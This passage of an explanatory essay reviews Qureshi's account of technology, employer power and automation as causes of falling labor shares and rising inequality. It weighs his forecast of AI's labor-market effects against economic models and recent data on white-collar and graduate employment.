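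Qureshi relies on a 2017 International Monetary Fund study to explain the overall decline. It attributes about half of the fall in advanced economies' labor shares to technology and about a quarter to global integration. The remaining quarter includes policies and institutions, along with other factors such as measurement problems. If these proportions are roughly right, weaker unions and minimum wages are a minor cause of the fall in advanced economies as a group. The study does not give a separate estimate for the United States, where both weakened a great deal.

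### Is it technology or power?

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no major role for market power or the decline of unions in US wage inequality. But they compared groups of workers with one another. If every employer had used its power to cut pay by a tenth, relative wages would have stayed the same and the researchers could not have detected the cut. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the labor share. It poses more of a problem for Qureshi's 2023 article for Brookings, which lists the erosion of minimum wages and collective bargaining among the causes of rising inequality.

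EPI takes nearly the opposite view. It blames policies that shifted power to employers, and calls technology an "alibi" for those policies. It argues that economists who stress technology usually assume a competitive labor market, where only supply or demand can move wages. They observe wages and supply, and infer from these how demand changed. But if employers have real power over pay, a change in union strength or the minimum wage could produce the same wages.

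EPI's best historical evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading, productivity accelerated, and most workers' wages grew well because unemployment was very low. EPI also compares countries. Between 2000 and 2022, the employment rate of Americans with a high-school education but no degree fell from about 77 to 71 percent, while the rate for the equivalent group in Germany rose from 70 to 83 percent, even though German firms had computers too. EPI counts Britain among the countries where the rate grew, but its own table shows a slightly lower rate there in 2022 than in 2000. Qureshi also argues from national differences, but EPI takes the conclusion further.

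EPI goes too far when it argues that technology can hardly have caused great disruption because productivity, its measure of technological progress, has grown slowly in the last two decades. The task model predicts slow productivity growth from so-so technologies. EPI's stronger argument is that the share of employment that moved between occupations fell from about 13 percent in the 1970s to about 6 percent in the 2000s, which would be odd if machines were displacing people faster than ever. But workers can lose tasks without changing occupation, so this evidence is not conclusive.

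EPI also describes how technology can lower pay by giving employers more power. An employer can get people to work hard by watching them closely, or by paying them so well that they fear losing the job. When monitoring gets cheaper, employers have less reason to pay well. Trucking companies first installed electronic recorders to check that drivers took their required rest, and some now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. The same recorders could prove that a driver spent six hours waiting to load at a port. EPI concludes that power is the real cause, since a strong union could have refused the recorders or demanded pay for the waiting. But without the recorders, the companies could not have watched their drivers so cheaply. Qureshi's account, in which technology and power interact, fits this case better than one that treats either as the sole cause.

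### Automation and the loss of well-paid jobs

Later research quantifies one such interaction. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. They call the excess a worker rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer's decision to pay more to encourage effort. Higher pay for dangerous work or scarce skills is not part of this rent.

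Firms are most tempted to automate these jobs, like the $30-an-hour job replaced by a $26 machine in the earlier example. Demand for the displaced workers' kind of work falls, and they also lose the rent when they move to an ordinary job. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of the rent "rent dissipation".

They looked for it in US data from 1980 to 2016. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect especially good jobs to be. They also identified high-rent jobs more directly, for instance by low quit rates, since people seldom quit unusually well-paid jobs. Automation had moved exposed workers out of those jobs, which on average paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives.

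They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups, with 10 percentage points coming from lost rents and 42 from the fall in demand. Inequality within the exposed groups shrank because the better-paid members lost the most. The savings from automation were enough to raise total factor productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but moving people out of jobs where they were especially valuable cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

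Some of the apparent loss of bargaining power is therefore an effect of automation. When a unionized plant replaces its welders with robots, the union wage premium disappears along with the jobs, even if labor law stays the same. The research is consistent with Qureshi's combined account and adds a mechanism that his own texts lack. It offers less support for his claim about dominant employers, because the rents in question are ones that workers had won.

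Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony would also encourage excessive automation. In the example of the firm with 100 workers, hiring one more costs the firm $25 an hour, although that worker would accept about $20. The firm would therefore choose a machine that does the job for $23, even though the worker would cost the economy less. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not estimate how often this happens.

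### Raising pay before taxes

Qureshi groups his remedies under predistribution, Jacob Hacker's term for policies that make market incomes more equal before taxes and transfers. He is interested in it partly because redistribution has weakened. In the BBVA essay, he cites OECD figures showing that taxes and transfers offset about 60 percent of the rise in market inequality in advanced economies from 1985 to 1995, but hardly any of the rise from 1995 to 2010.

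In his 2021 paper, Qureshi blames weaker unions and weaker minimum wages, but neither appears among his five areas for reform. The 2022 overview adds labor standards, minimum wage laws and collective bargaining, crediting Autor. Competition policy was among his proposed reforms from the start. He wants stricter control of mergers, including those between firms that do not compete directly, and rules that give rivals access to data. He points out that Facebook bought more than 70 companies in about 15 years. Kaushik Basu, in the same report, wants antitrust law to protect workers and small businesses as well as consumers. This would matter if, for example, two hospitals merged and left local nurses with only one employer.

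Portable benefits are also relevant here, although Qureshi presents them mainly as protection for people between jobs. If workers keep their health coverage when they leave an employer, they lose less by leaving, and e rises. An increase in e from 4 to 5 would raise pay from 80 to about 83 percent of marginal output.

When employers have monopsony power, a minimum wage can increase hiring as well as pay. At a legal minimum of $22, the firm in the example has to pay every worker $22 whether or not it hires more, so the next worker costs $22 instead of $25. The firm then has reason to hire more people, and the $23 machine is no longer the cheaper option. EPI cites this kind of reasoning to explain why studies often find that large increases in the minimum wage have no significant effect on employment. Above $25, the advantage disappears, and raising the minimum makes hiring less attractive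 and machines more attractive. That threshold depends on e, which varies across labor markets.

Collective bargaining runs into the same limit sooner, because unions often aim for wages well above what their members could earn elsewhere, and those are the jobs that firms most want to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention an exception, in which workers and firms agree on terms that also keep employment at an efficient level. For a union, that means negotiating over jobs and machines as well as pay. EPI's example is the Hollywood writers' contract, which lets writers use AI but bars studios from using it to undermine writers' claims to credit. The contract protects credit more clearly than jobs, and most American workers have no union to negotiate such terms for them.

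## How disruptive Qureshi expects AI to be

Qureshi expects AI to make incomes less equal, possibly much less equal, unless governments act. He does not expect it to cause mass unemployment. He developed this forecast in stages between 2017 and 2024.

| Qureshi's premise | When he stated it |
|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment failed | 2017 |
| New jobs and tasks will prevent it again | 2022 and 2024 |
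| In higher-skilled work, AI may displace tasks more than whole occupations | 2021 to 2024 |
| Higher-skilled workers usually find it easier to adapt | 2021 to 2024 |
| Without new policies, inequality "could reach much higher levels" | 2022 and 2024 |

Coulibaly and Qureshi restated the forecast in *Turning technology into a catalyst for shared prosperity*, a 2024 Brookings commentary that is Qureshi's latest known statement on AI and jobs. His next book, *New Global Dynamics*, came out that November. He edited it with Daehee Jeong of the Korea Development Institute, and its chapters cover globalization, industry, trade and finance. According to Brookings, he now researches multilateralism.

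The commentary's passage on AI and skills repeats the 2022 overview almost word for word, although OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Neither text gives a number or a date for "much higher levels", so the warning is hard to test.

### What Autor is uncertain about

According to both texts, nobody knows how far AI's abilities will extend. In 2022 Qureshi credited this point to Autor, who explains it in a chapter of the same report. Conventional software needs explicit rules, so economists could predict fairly well which work it would take over. AI learns from examples instead. Nobody can define a chair in a way that includes stools and excludes tables, but a program trained on enough labeled pictures can recognize one. Because AI doesn't need explicit rules, the distinction between routine and non-routine work no longer shows whose job is at risk. Autor finds it harder to say what AI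 cannot do than what it can.

Autor is "certain" that new tasks will emerge and does not foresee a time when human labor stops being scarce. But he can't say which skills will lose their value, and he warns that AI's speed may make the disruption especially severe.

Autor therefore supports Qureshi's forecast about unemployment. The premise about higher-skilled work, which Qureshi hedges with "may", fits less well with Autor's uncertainty, because if it is hard to name anything AI can't do, it is also hard to say which part of a lawyer's job will remain.

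### Whether this time is different

In the 2017 op-ed, Qureshi lists "bleak estimates" that put 47 percent of jobs at risk in the United States, 57 percent in OECD countries and two-thirds in developing economies. He answers that the economists John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief made similar predictions that did not come true. Keynes is an awkward example, because in 1930 he called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment". Despite the historical record, 35 to 40 percent of leading US economists in a 2017 poll that Autor cites thought robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially.

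Skidelsky reports the best-known reply to the historical argument, which comes from Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*. Ford accepts that technology has always created new industries, but he argues that information technology is now a utility, like electricity, and that any new industry will use it fully from the start. New industries will therefore employ few people, while the old ones that lose jobs, such as retail and food preparation, employ many. Ford concludes that job creation will at some point fall permanently short.

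Much new work has come from outside the new industries where Ford mainly looks for it. Autor and his co-authors estimated that more than 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. Some, such as wind turbine technician, came from new technology, but just as many, including beautician, conference planner and sommelier, came from higher incomes, changing tastes or an aging population. If AI makes people richer, they may spend the extra money on services that have little to do with AI.

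Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI makes a stronger case than Ford. *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (Manning, 2024) points out that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do all cognitive work, "including newly invented tasks", better and more cheaply than people. As Autor notes, people plausibly did most new activities first in the past, and machines took over once the work had become routine. Workers earned their living in that interval, but it disappears if AI can do a new task as soon as someone invents it.

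The historical record can't settle how disruptive AI will be, because no earlier machine could learn new work in general. It still gives good reason to expect new jobs as long as people remain better or cheaper at some things, or customers prefer a person. Official figures may be slow to show whether those jobs are appearing, since work that emerges from new technologies is hard to capture in standard labor data, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*.

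### Tasks, occupations and AI agents

Qureshi contrasts AI's likely effect on skilled work with earlier automation, which he says displaced whole jobs at the low and middle levels. But automation is usually partial at every level. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in a 2017 study, which Skidelsky cites, that machines could fully take over less than 5 percent of occupations, but could do at least 30 percent of the tasks in 60 percent of occupations. Clerical occupations still exist, but they employ a much smaller share of workers than they once did.

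AI can also eliminate jobs when it takes over only some of a worker's tasks. Suppose ten analysts each spend 30 percent of their time on work that an AI system takes over. The occupation survives, but seven analysts can now do what ten did before. The firm has a reason to keep all ten only if demand for their work rises by about 43 percent or the firm finds new work for them.

AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own, put more strain on the premise. By late 2026 they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A programmer who used an AI tool in 2022 got back a few lines of code and had to fit them into the rest of the program. An agent does much of the fitting as well. It reads the existing code, makes the change, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Someone still has to decide what to build and whether the result is good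 enough, so strictly speaking the agent has displaced tasks and the occupation remains. But those remaining tasks belong mostly to senior developers, and a junior developer who used to carry out the assignments may have little left. (Software suits agents unusually well, because running a program shows quickly whether it works. There is no comparable test for a legal brief.)

The idea that skilled workers adapt more easily is also harder to support for those starting their careers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new college graduates by how exposed their majors are to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Those moves are a form of adaptation, but a downward one like that Qureshi described for displaced clerks. Experienced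 professionals may well be doing better, and the finding does not show that graduates adapt worse than people without degrees.

### A model in which AI makes pay more equal

The most direct challenge to Qureshi's warning about inequality is Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026). They built a model in which workers have five kinds of skill (manual, math, social, technical and verbal) and every task requires a certain level of each. A worker who falls one point short of a requirement, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3 percent less productive at that task. They estimated these relationships from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, then had language models rate how AI could affect each task.

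In their model, AI can automate a task or make people faster at it, as in earlier task models. It can also simplify the task so that it takes less skill. For example, a clerk with a good AI assistant might draft a contract that once needed a lawyer.

*Results with moderate AI progress*

| Assumption | Average wages | Wages at the 90th percentile relative to the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts AI | up 28% | down 24% |
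| Adoption is costly, most of all for low-skill workers | up 0.3% | down 15% |

In the first row, a worker at the 90th percentile who used to earn five times as much as one at the 10th would earn 3.8 times as much. Wages at the very top barely change. Verbal skills lose the most value, and some degrees, including law and philosophy, also lose value. Administrative jobs decline while construction and manufacturing become more important. These results support Qureshi's expectation that AI will reach higher-skilled work, but on pay they contradict his warning about inequality.

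Nearly all the equalizing effect comes from simplification. When Althoff and Reichardt leave it out, inequality rises slightly. They include it because of experiments in which AI helped the least skilled workers most. In one study that Manning describes, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14 percent on average and that of novices by much more. Manning doubts this will last. An assistant that helps novices answer customers may later answer most customers by itself, and novices would then be the most likely to lose their jobs. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, about a year after the company laid off 700 employees.

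AI agents that finish whole assignments strengthen Manning's doubt, because simplifying a task helps low-skill workers only if a person still does it. The more work agents complete from start to finish, the closer the outcome comes to the version of the model without simplification.

The model also covers only part of what Qureshi means by inequality, because it tracks wages but not how income is divided between workers and owners. It cannot be used to test his forecast about unemployment either, because every worker in it chooses an occupation and prices adjust until markets clear.

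### A model in which wages rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper, divide the economy differently. Intelligence work is anything a person could do remotely. Physical work needs a body on the spot, which makes surgery and classroom teaching physical. The economy needs both, just as a meal needs a cook as well as a recipe. Total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

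Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight of physical output, which they set at 0.2. The value of ρ (rho) reflects how easily one kind of output can replace the other. They set it at about −0.67, which makes replacement difficult. With those values and physical output fixed at 1, the formula gives:

| Intelligence output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
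| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| unlimited | 11.2 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, while the third raises it by about a fifth. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". They can therefore accept that AI is improving very fast without predicting equally fast economic growth.

In their baseline simulation, AI gradually takes over intelligence tasks while the stocks of AI and physical equipment stay the same. Wages rise at first because output grows, then fall because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and share the same tools, vehicles and buildings. In Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu warns that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. The paper's rough estimate of that share for 2018 was 14 percent.

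The fall in wages is less robust than the saturation. Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the weights, including τ, to illustrate a rise and fall. At τ = 0.35, wages never drop. They also don't drop in the baseline economy if the stock of AI keeps growing, even if it doubles only every two years. In that case, wages fall only if virtual products are good substitutes for physical ones, as when an online course replaces a classroom.

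Kording and Marinescu therefore show how Qureshi could be right about jobs even if many workers end up worse off. In their model, everyone finds work, but often in existing physical jobs, and total output keeps rising even while wages fall. This gives some support to the warning about inequality. It also makes his forecast less dependent on new tasks, because displaced workers can find jobs without them. Qureshi argued in 2017 against one of the remedies they suggest, slowing automation while investing in physical capital.

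They also offer a test that doesn't depend on the chosen weights. In their model, further automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is falling. A stable or rising share would therefore rule out a drop in wages from further automation, though a falling share doesn't prove that wages will drop.

### The missing white-collar jobs

That share does seem to be falling in the United States, if white-collar work is a fair stand-in for intelligence work. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5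 million, or 4.5 percent. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers stress that companies are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

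AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Those explanations fit the start of the decline better, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023. The entry-level postings are clearer evidence of AI's effect, although software companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily in the pandemic and so had more hiring to reverse.

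So far the figures fit Qureshi's forecast about unemployment, since the economy gained 3.7 million jobs overall. They are harder to reconcile with his confidence in skilled workers. Autor's 2022 chapter cites early, tentative evidence of this from a study of online job postings from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised more jobs for AI specialists and modestly reduced their other hiring, but the researchers could not yet detect any effect on whole occupations or industries.

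### Developing economies and the safety net

For developing economies, Qureshi worries more about slower growth than about mass layoffs, and he relies largely on Rodrik. When wages rose in one country, simple factory work used to move to a poorer one, which could then start to industrialize. Automation weakens the advantage of low wages, so this work may instead stay in China or return to rich countries. In many middle-income countries, manufacturing's share of employment has already begun to fall at much lower incomes than it did in the rich world, which Rodrik calls "premature deindustrialization". If poor countries catch up more slowly as a result, global inequality could start rising again. Qureshi sees other routes to growth, including food processing, tourism and services delivered online. Online services look riskier in 2026 than they did in 2022, because an AI agent can also attempt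 the work that someone in Nairobi can do remotely for a client in London.

Qureshi's proposed safety net is mainly for people who move between jobs. He wants portable benefits and unemployment insurance that replaces income and supports retraining. In 2017 he also mentioned a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which Finland and Ontario were then testing. He listed it alongside a negative income tax without endorsing either, and left both out of the 2022 overview. His approach makes sense if he is right that new jobs will keep appearing. But unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so it does little for a graduate whom nobody has hired. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, has proposed a plan that comes closer to helping that graduate. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs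 in caregiving, education and public services, and would put full employment ahead of cash payments.
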